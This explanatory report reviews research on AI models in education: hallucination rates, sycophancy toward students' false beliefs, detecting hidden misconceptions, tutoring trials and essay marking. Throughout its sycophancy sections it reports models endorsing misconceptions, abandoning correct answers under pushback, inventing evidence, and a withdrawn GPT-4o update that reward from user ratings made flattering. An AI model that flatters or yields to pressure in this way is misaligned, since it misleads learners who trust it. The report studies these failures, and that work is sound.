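Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 scores higher. If each loses three points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. The heavier penalty is probably closer to the situation of a student who can't spot a false answer.

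A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The model with the lowest rate may also be unavailable to schools. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported at the end of September that only selected users had access to that model.

The best models have improved a lot in a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models had net scores barely above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported hallucination rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. The benchmark has since dropped questions that became too easy, so comparing scores from then and now probably understates the progress.

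Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the earlier version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and got more right, but its higher hallucination rate offset that gain in the net score.

The ranking may already have changed. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The benchmark's questions are also much harder than most homework, so a student should see far fewer errors on common topics.

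The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives this benchmark 15% of the overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Under those weights, the model that knew 70 answers and guessed the other 30 would earn 7.6 of the 15 points. If it abstained on those 30, it would earn 12.

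## Why do models go along with a student's mistaken belief?

A model can repeat a student's error even when it would answer a neutral question correctly. The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, but many students in Britain think summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. The Earth is actually closest in early January. This mistaken belief can enter a chat in three ways.

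A student may build a mistaken belief into a question, such as "How much closer is the Earth to the Sun in summer?" A model might reply, "About 5 million kilometres." That is the real difference between the Earth's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, but the answer seems to confirm the mistake.

The student may state the belief outright: "Summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Can you make that sound more scientific?" The model polishes the sentence and adds a line about elliptical orbits.

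A model may also start with the right answer and then abandon it. For example, it explains that Earth's tilt causes the seasons, the student types, "No, my notes say it's the distance," and the model apologises and agrees.

Polishing the false sentence and apologising for a correct explanation both look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or praising the user ahead of accuracy. The answer in kilometres may have a different cause.

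### How a false premise gets through

The question about kilometres presupposes that the Earth is closer in summer. People often accept the assumptions in a sentence so that the conversation can continue, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. A distance is also the most likely reply to a question that asks for one, whether or not the model has learned to please people.

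Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested a small Italian model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, using five kinds of prompt that each contained a falsehood about the fact. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for one to four. If a tendency to please users were the main cause, the model should have accepted the stated falsehoods at least as often. But those prompts also asked for the truth, which probably explains much of the gap.

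The right answer was often still detectable inside the network. The researchers took 25 cases where the model had given the false answer and removed the internal signal for the false word. This corrected 11 of the answers, while removing a random signal corrected none.

Larger models also fail to challenge false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models available in December 2025, with reasoning switched on, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, including 32% for GPT-5 Mini and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the strongest requests, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Some of that rise may come from models following an instruction to argue one side, as they would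 for a debate speech.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made models less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers were more decisive. Of 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim, 57% expressed doubt in the written reasoning, which a student who reads only the final answer could easily miss. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

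### How training can reward agreement

Preference training uses people's ratings, and people tend to like replies that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 adults about conflicts with other people. Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed with them. If developers train models on ratings like these, they reward the models for agreeing with users.

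The same study, published in *Science*, compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These figures concern personal advice and conflicts, so they don't show how often a model will agree with a student's mistaken belief, such as that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer.

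Cheng and Lee's team did not train a model on the ratings, so their experiments show an incentive but not its effect. An incident at OpenAI is closer to direct evidence. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report in *Invisible Saboteurs* that OpenAI attributed the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

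### When a student pushes back

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, May 2026) introduced EduFrameTrap, a test made up of short tutoring conversations. A simulated student states a misconception, the model replies, the student pushes back, and the model replies again. The main test set has 252 misconceptions from mathematics, computer science, economics and the natural sciences, each in nine versions.

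GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies, but they were vulnerable to different kinds of pressure:

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks for reassurance ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced terms that don't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |

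A student might use jargon to defend a mistake, such as bringing up relativity to defend one about everyday motion. When the student sounded least sure, Claude accepted the mistake 27% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% otherwise. GPT-5.2's results depended little on how confident the student sounded.

The true rate may be higher than 14%. The same two models did the first round of marking, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers reviewed the 530 replies on which the two models disagreed and judged 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that neither model had marked as sycophantic and found that 10 were. If the same share of all such replies were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23%. Sycophancy can be hard to identify, though, because a tactful correction can look like giving in.

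Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the reply after the pushback, so in some of these failures the model may have accepted the misconception from the start rather than given in to pressure. The conversations were also synthetic, and the study did not measure learning.

### How wording and pressure change a factual answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026), Dutta, Patil and Bajaj separated errors caused by pressure from errors caused by ignorance by using only questions that a model had already answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then proposed a particular wrong answer, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, then insisting on it, and finally citing an authority. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, but switched to Belgrade under pressure.

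Eight small models running on the researchers' own computer adopted the wrong answer in 52% to 96% of cases. Six larger models, which the researchers reached through online services, did so much less often:

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (two sizes) | 4.0% and 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.6% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different sets of questions, but it suggests that some recent models resist pressure well. Newer versions do not always resist it better than older ones. On 120 questions that both Qwen models had first answered correctly, Qwen 3.8 gave in about 16 percentage points more often than Qwen 3.6. The study did not include the leading commercial models of late 2026.

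The results also depended heavily on how the user disagreed. The researchers tried 12 alternatives to their standard one-message contradiction on three of the small models. On average, the alternatives lowered the rate of giving in by 13 to 29 points. For Qwen 3.5 4B, some wordings lowered it by 22 points and others raised it by as much as 8. Spreading the pressure over several messages, instead of putting it all in the last one, raised the same model's rate by 27 points but made no reliable difference to the other two models tested. A single percentage from any of these tests therefore partly reflects how the user's disagreement was worded and spread across messages.

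Asking the model how sure it is would not have exposed the errors. In a closer analysis, two of the small models stated at least 80% confidence in 123 of 124 false answers they gave under pressure.

A model still retains the correct fact after it goes along with a wrong answer. After Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a wrong answer, the researchers asked the original question again. It answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole argument still in the chat, and 42 when they replaced the argument with a neutral exchange. The larger models mostly recovered either way, answering 79 of 87 correctly in the same chat and 75 of 87 in a new one. Starting a new chat may therefore help with some small models, but it doesn't solve the problem for all models.

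### What an agreeable chatbot does to a learner's work

Bo and colleagues tested the effect on people in an experiment published in October 2025. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

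Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In a hidden first step, another model compared the student's message with the solutions and listed any misconceptions. The researchers told one chatbot to support the student's beliefs even when they were wrong. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistakes.

The researchers scored each program on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant it performed as well as a fully repaired version. Students improved their programs by an average of 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 41 and 63 points. That implies 95% confidence intervals of roughly 32% to 67% for the first average and −22% to 31% for the second, so the sycophantic chatbot may have given no help at all. The difference between the two chatbots is unlikely to be due to chance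 (*p* = 0.003).

Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates, but unhelpful over-reliance, such as applying a wrong fix that the chatbot had endorsed, made up 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student received code for an irrelevant fix and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

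The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the task before and after using each chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot weakened their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no reliable effect. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the two, so the chatbots seem to have changed how sure students were more than whether they agreed with a statement. Corrections didn't always work. One student rejected a correct diagnosis and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

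Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only differences in things like formatting or tone. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and some blamed their own prompts for the poorer advice.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap between ordinary chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot received a list of misconceptions based on the solutions, which a normal assistant would not have. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, but in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code".

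### Correcting a student who is right

A model that challenges more false beliefs may also challenge more true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared ways of making models check a question's premises. Methods that caught more false premises also tended to "correct" more true ones, because the models were poor at checking facts.

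In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash used web search to judge premises about people, places and other entities. It rejected 94% of the false premises but also 24% of the true ones. The researchers estimated from 100 real chatbot questions that about 13% contain a false premise. At that rate, among 100 questions with one premise each, the model would catch 12 of the 13 false premises and wrongly reject 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be mistaken. Students learning a new topic may hold more false beliefs than the average user, but even if 20% of their premises were false, only about half of the corrections would be right.

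A model that never backs down has a similar problem. If a student points out that it left out the minus signs from (−3)³ when working out (−2)⁵ × (−3)³, the model should change its answer. Dutta and colleagues tried a safeguard. When a model changed its answer, they asked it the question again without the conversation, and kept the new answer only if two such checks agreed. This removed the remaining false answers, which had been 2 in 200. But when the user's correction was true, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

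Three of the small models in that study mostly followed the user's claim instead of weighing the evidence. After they had adopted a wrong answer, a true correction with no supporting evidence led them to the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user made a false claim and the prompt included a verified passage contradicting it, they answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases.

A student who says "my notes say I'm right" may also have a point. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions. For example, courses differ on whether zero is a natural number. A model could ask the student to copy out the relevant line to find out whether the notes follow a different convention, the notes contain a mistake, or the student has misread them.

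## Can a model tell what a student has understood?

Sycophancy can lead a model to accept a mistake a student states. But students rarely state their misconceptions, the stable wrong ideas that lead to predictable errors. A teacher usually has to infer them from a few words of explanation or some untidy working, and so does a model that tutors or gives feedback.

Suppose a student gives −3 as the answer to (−8) − (−5). The student's written explanation is that taking 5 from 8 leaves 3, which becomes −3 "since there are negatives". The student has the right answer, because subtracting −5 is the same as adding 5, and −8 + 5 = −3. But the student seems to have ignored the signs, subtracted the smaller number from the larger, and put a minus sign in front. For (−5) − (−8), this method also gives −3, but the correct answer is −5 + 8 = 3.

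The rule works whenever both numbers are negative and the first is further from zero. A student could get full marks on a worksheet of such problems, and a program that checks only the answers would confirm the wrong rule.

The phrase "since there are negatives" suggests that the student is confused, but the explanation doesn't quite prove it. Someone who understands negative numbers might write the same words as shorthand for "going up 5 from −8 leaves me 3 below zero", so it takes another question to be sure.

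### How often do models catch flawed reasoning behind a right answer?

The example comes from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, May 2026), which uses 20,964 responses from real students to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Each response included an answer and a short explanation. Human experts had found that 343 of the responses, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with flawed reasoning.

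Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of these hidden misconceptions, and T5-small, a much smaller model the researchers had trained for the task, caught 57%. These figures are rough because the test contained only 61 hidden misconceptions. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 72% to 91%. Even so, its lead over T5-small is unlikely to be due to chance.

The small model distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so it had probably learned to check the answer more than the reasoning. An exploratory analysis supports this. The answer influenced the model's decision more than the explanation did when the model missed a misconception, and less when it caught one.

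False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the right answers that had sound reasoning. Because hidden misconceptions are so rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that it would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each one it found. In 1,000 responses, that means roughly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misconception (16) | 13 | 3 |
| No hidden misconception (984) | 57 | 927 |

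A teacher who followed up all 70 flags would find a real problem in fewer than one in five. If each student in a class of 30 answered ten such questions, the model would find about four hidden misconceptions and raise about 17 false alarms.

The estimate may be too pessimistic for a school that uses the model to check only right answers. The ratio of 4.3 comes from applying the 6% rate to all the other responses, including wrong answers, which an answer key would already have caught. Without those wrong answers, the same rate would give about 36 false alarms per 1,000 responses, or just under three per find.

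Other models did worse on this measure. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B found about as many hidden misconceptions as Gemini, but they mislabelled 32% and 45%, respectively, of the right answers that had sound reasoning. Letting Gemini reason for longer didn't help, and slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

### Better numbers, model solutions and follow-up questions

Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions. One was (−8) − (−5), and the other asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15, where students can reach 6 without understanding proportion. Among the other 13, questions that students can answer by following a memorised procedure were no more likely to hide a misconception than questions about concepts.

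The simplest remedy is therefore to change the numbers. Before setting a question, a teacher can check whether any common wrong rule gives the right answer. If (−8) − (−5) is replaced with (−5) − (−8), the misconception produces a wrong answer, which the teacher can spot without a language model.

Another remedy is to give the model reference reasoning, a short description of how a correct solution should go. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) found that this cut false alarms on sound reasoning from 25.4% to 18.0% for Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, but left the detection rate at 84%, although the researchers' earlier experiments had suggested that it could improve detection. Even counting only right answers, the model still raises about eight false alarms for each piece of flawed reasoning it finds.

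The follow-up also let the model answer "needs clarification" when an explanation was too brief to judge. Gemma put another 12% of the hidden misconceptions in this category. In most of these cases, the human experts had not identified a specific misconception either.

A follow-up question can then show whether the student has understood. The student who wrote "since there are negatives" could explain why the answer is negative, or try (−5) − (−8). Follow-up questions also make false alarms less harmful, because explaining a correct method is useful practice. However, the researchers generated them for only seven cases, and no students have answered them yet.

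### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A wrong answer doesn't show what the student did wrong. In the 1970s, Brown and Burton argued that many arithmetic errors come from "bugs", small faults in an otherwise correct procedure that a student applies consistently. A teacher who can identify the bug can predict the student's next mistake.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tests this idea using 101 documented misconceptions written as computer programs. In one item, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13, apparently by taking the square root of each part and adding 8 and 5. The model must predict the same student's answer for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The expected wrong answer is 11, and the correct one is about 8.5.

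Nine models solved 66% of the problems but predicted only 40% of the student's wrong answers when the new problem had a different form. Seeing the student's steps as well as the answer raised the score by 3 to 15 points, which is a good reason to ask students to show their working. Three of the larger models were also given a description of the misconception but still produced the expected wrong answer less than half the time, so inferring the misconception was not their only difficulty.

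Real conversations are messier than these generated examples. For *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) collected 922 conversations in which a human tutor was at least 75% sure of the student's misconception. The tutors labelled 546 different misconceptions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose from the full list, it ranked the right label first less often than a simple program that matched keywords.

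Breaking the task into steps worked better. A model first described the misconception in its own words, a search program found the most similar labels, and a model then ranked those labels. A trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the best results overall.

One example shows why the labels are hard to get right. A student said 7² is 14. The tutor labeled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, and the model labeled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both labels explain the answer 14, but only the model's predicts that the student will say 7³ is 21, so asking for 7³ would help tell them apart.

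Human experts also disagree about why a student is stuck. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' and people's diagnoses in school mathematics tutoring sessions. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human raters scored 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences. After they reached a consensus, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60 against it, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.56 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.52.

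These models agreed with the consensus about as closely as the two people had agreed with each other. But the models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. When three models give a teacher the same diagnosis, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because they may all miss the same things.

### Seeing the correct solution instead of the student's

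Part of the difficulty may be that models are so strongly trained to solve problems correctly. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed reasoning with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer about 70% of the time and the student's wrong answer only 22% to 26% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, gave the student's answer 70% of the time.

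The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a student's wrong answer. In the problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10, but the student answered 4. The model worked out 10 correctly, then subtracted 6 for no good reason and got 4. A more natural explanation is that the student subtracted both numbers from 12, since 12 − 5 − 3 = 4.

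Opus may have recognised the mistakes and fixed them despite its instructions, so these results don't show that it misunderstood them. The flawed reasoning also came from GPT-3.5 playing a student, not from real children.

*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real students' handwritten or hand-drawn answers to school mathematics problems. The models answered teachers' questions about each image, including simple ones about what the student had drawn. On these descriptive questions, accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower when the student's work contained an error, even among students' answers to the same problem.

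When one of the researchers redrew 336 of the images neatly, the four models tested on them still did worse on work with errors, so untidy work was not the main reason. Many of the models' mistakes came from describing the solution a student should have written. One student had drawn 12 squares, but a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Of the wrong descriptions the researchers could check for this, 29% to 35% matched what students with correct solutions had done.

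The models did worst on questions about whether the student's work was correct and what errors it contained. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, some did little better than guessing. Some models tended to miss errors and others tended to report errors that weren't there, and models from the same company didn't consistently err in the same direction. Giving the models a teacher's written description of the image helped but didn't close the gap. A photograph of a student's page can supply missing context, but a model may recognize the expected solution in it instead of the student's mistake.

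### When the model already has the right answers

Teachers can give a model the correct answers in advance, which should prevent many errors. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) tested this with a mock exam in an introductory statistics course in Munich. Seventy students took the exam, and GPT-4 wrote feedback using the questions, the students' answers, the correct solutions and the marking guidelines. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

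Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained at least one error, an average of more than two per student. The researchers defined errors broadly to include anything likely to confuse a beginner.

About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% for right answers. The feedback was therefore less reliable for the students who most needed an explanation.

Students could probably spot some of the errors. One question had a correct answer that people spend about €0.30 more on holidays for each extra euro of income. In ten cases, this was marked wrong and the feedback gave the correct answer as 30 cents, as in the sample solution. Other feedback had stray English words in a German sentence, or added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs. Mistakes like these waste time, and an unsure student might still doubt a correct answer.

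Other errors were much harder to notice. One question included a variable that was 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. In 30 cases, the feedback treated it as the number of children. A result of −200 for this variable would mean that households with children spend €200 less on holidays than similar households without. If the variable were the number of children, the same result would mean €200 less for each child, or €600 less for a family with three. Both interpretations sound reasonable, and a student just learning about such variables has little basis for rejecting the wrong one.

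In another 14 cases, the feedback showed one valid formula for a statistic but explained the steps of another. In eight more, the explanation was misleading because it confused ordinal variables, which have ordered categories, with variables whose categories have no order.

Two of the 38 exercises accounted for at least 64 of the 167 errors, and 13 exercises had none. A teacher could find many such problems by running a few typical right and wrong answers through the system before students use it. Writing the solution to accept equivalent answers, such as €0.30, and repeating how each variable is defined might prevent some errors.

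### How do models compare with human tutors?

Despite these weaknesses, models can write good tutoring replies. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 conversations. The replies came from expert tutors, a novice tutor and seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Human raters had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what to do next.

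The larger models scored close to the experts on average, and the novice scored well below them. But the models were less likely than the experts to press students to explain their reasoning or check their accuracy, both of which were associated with higher ratings. The models were also more polite, and more polite replies tended to get slightly lower ratings. The study covers single replies from older models and doesn't measure what students learned.

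Two trials measured learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages, and human tutors checked each one before it reached the pupil. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with tiny changes or none, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Tutors most often edited drafts for pacing, because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had had enough.

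After a session with the supervised model, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the model may have had no advantage.

The other trial, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), had no human checking the model's messages. It recruited 2,383 adult students from a range of subjects for a paid study and tested them on questions written to match the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. After an hour of tutoring, students with a human tutor had improved by 0.6 percentage points more than those with an AI tutor, which was within the range the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent. For the verbal section alone, they could not establish equivalence.

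People with an AI tutor also gained about six points more than people who watched unrelated videos. But no group practised GRE questions without a tutor, so some of that gain may come from the practice. The researchers only tested people straight afterwards, so they don't know how much people remembered later. Handshake AI funded and ran the study.

Neither trial tested whether a model can find a hidden misconception. LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each pupil's wrong answer, and the GRE tutors received a list of the questions each person had got wrong. In the UK trial, a pupil who got the first question right, even by using a wrong rule, would not have had a tutoring session. The results are still encouraging for teachers who can supply a diagnosis, or whose questions reveal the misconception.

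### What counts as successful tutoring?

Much of the research on AI tutors uses simulated students, and its results can depend heavily on how researchers define success. In *MisconceptDialogue* (October 2026), Lee, Woo and colleagues had five small models tutor a simulated student with a known misconception. After five turns, the student tried a new problem, and the researchers scored the 2,250 conversations in different ways.

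The tutors succeeded 42.1% of the time when the student's reply had to contain the exact expected answer, and 81.3% of the time when GPT-5-mini judged whether the student had solved the problem, giving credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning. Under either method, the tutors differed from each other by at most about seven points. A company could therefore report that its tutor usually fails or usually succeeds, depending on which scoring method it used.

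Exact matching rejected 949 conversations that the judge accepted. In 222 of these, the student had given the right number in a form that exact matching missed. In the other 727, the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or for the reasoning. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge. In a sample of 100 clear conversations, they counted 88% as successes, compared with 89% for the judge and 52% for exact matching.

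Exact matching can also be too lenient, because it would accept the student who gets −3 by the wrong rule. A fairer test of a tutor would check both the answer and the explanation, on a problem where the old misconception gives a wrong answer.

The researchers also tested whether an accurate diagnosis improved the tutoring. The tutors succeeded 76.6% of the time when given the correct diagnosis and 80.8% when given a deliberately wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered regardless of what the tutor explained. A real student who gets a good explanation of the wrong misconception may not recover so easily.

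## Can a model mark student writing, and do teachers catch its errors?

To mark an essay, a model receives the task, the student's text and usually a rubric, which describes what work at each level should look like. It then writes a mark and reasons for it. The model writes its reply in order, so reasons that come after the mark can't have influenced it, however convincing they sound.

A rubric covers the qualities its author expected to see, so an original essay may match few of its descriptions. Models may also mark down irony, which they misread more often than plain requests. Suppose the task is to argue for or against school uniform, and a student solemnly proposes that pupils should also have identical haircuts and opinions. This may be the cleverest argument against uniform in the class, but a model that misses the satire might mark it down as an extreme argument for uniform with no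 evidence. The main marking studies of 2026 don't test irony or originality separately, but they do show how models mark the best work and correct answers given in an unexpected form.

### Middling marks for the best and worst essays

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Staff had already marked these for the students' degrees. The Cambridge-led team used 153 assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then compared the models' marks with the staff's on the other 608.

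The table compares the three models' combined mark, a weighted average, with the human mark. UK degree classes are mostly ten marks wide, with a First starting at 70 and an upper second at 60. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the models put the assignments in the same order as staff, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders.

| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
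|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.39 |

*AI in University Assessment*, OpRaise's May 2026 report, gives the range for degree class as 35% to 65% in its summary, but the highest figure in its table is 63%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. About 36% of the Manchester Metropolitan assignments had human marks in the 60s, so a marker who gave everyone an upper second would have matched the human class as often as the models did. At Cambridge, that marker would have matched it 53% of the time. The rank correlations show that the models detected some differences in quality, but at Manchester Metropolitan this didn't help them choose the right class.

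The main problem was that all three models bunched their marks around 61:

| Human mark | Average error in the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 or above | 11.9 too low |

An essay that staff marked at 75 might therefore get about 63 from a model, and lose its First.

Some of this would happen with any second marker. Every mark involves some luck, so an essay with an unusually high first mark tends to get a lower mark from someone else. Corsi and colleagues cite older research in which the correlation between two human markers on compulsory psychology courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At a correlation of 0.47, a ten-point gap between two essays would shrink to 4.7 points on average, if both markers spread their marks equally widely. With the models, it shrank to between 2.5 and 3 points, which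 is too much for luck in the human marks alone to explain.

The same research puts the Cambridge result within the normal range for human markers, the Nottingham result at the bottom of that range and the Manchester Metropolitan result below it. The comparison is indirect, because the team had only one official mark for each assignment. People also find essays harder to mark consistently than mathematics. In *Marking consistency metrics*, an older official analysis of school exams in England, a candidate's chance of getting the "definitive" grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature.

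### Why better prompts and extra models didn't help

Telling the three models to stop bunching their marks improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Giving them the university's full rubric didn't help either, and it increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks.

By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on marking law answers, concludes that an analytic rubric written for the task does the most to improve models' agreement with human markers. The kind of rubric may explain the difference. A university's general criteria might include "critical insight", but a rubric for one legal problem can list the issues a good answer should raise.

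Adding a second model is a poor check, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least. Asking the same model again is no better. OpRaise reports that when the team had the models re-mark a sample of essays, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time.

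The models in this study marked about two or three points below staff on average, but two versions of ChatGPT were too generous when they marked 50 bioscience essays for another study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. Times Higher Education reported that result in *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). A school therefore can't correct for a model's strictness by using a figure from elsewhere.

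### Do models reward style?

The University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), says that the models, unlike human examiners, gave higher marks for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. But in the full paper, published in October, longer essays and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from human examiners too. Of the three, only sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but not the human ones.

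Overall, the models' marks did correlate more strongly with style than human marks did. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11% for human marks. This correlation doesn't show that a student could gain marks by lengthening their sentences. Students who write complex sentences may also make the kinds of arguments that the models mark more highly.

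Experiments that change the style of an answer give more direct evidence, but their results differ. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that writing style severely biased the essay marks of two older open-weight models but had little effect in mathematics and programming. The scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gave similar scores to answers in simple and complex language, and padding an answer didn't raise its score. Human marks can be more closely tied to length than a model's. On one set of essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the correlation with length was 0.71 for human scores and lower for the model's.

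If a model gives higher marks to complex sentences, it could mark down students who write plainly, including many who are still learning English. A teacher can test for this by rewriting a few essays in simpler sentences, without changing the argument, and comparing the marks.

### Where model marking works better

Models are much better at marking tasks that have a clear right answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers on several kinds of physics work. Only three could mark plots, because the other two didn't accept images.

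| Work | Rank correlation between individual models and people |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions, without a solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Scientific plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays | −0.10 to 0.15 |

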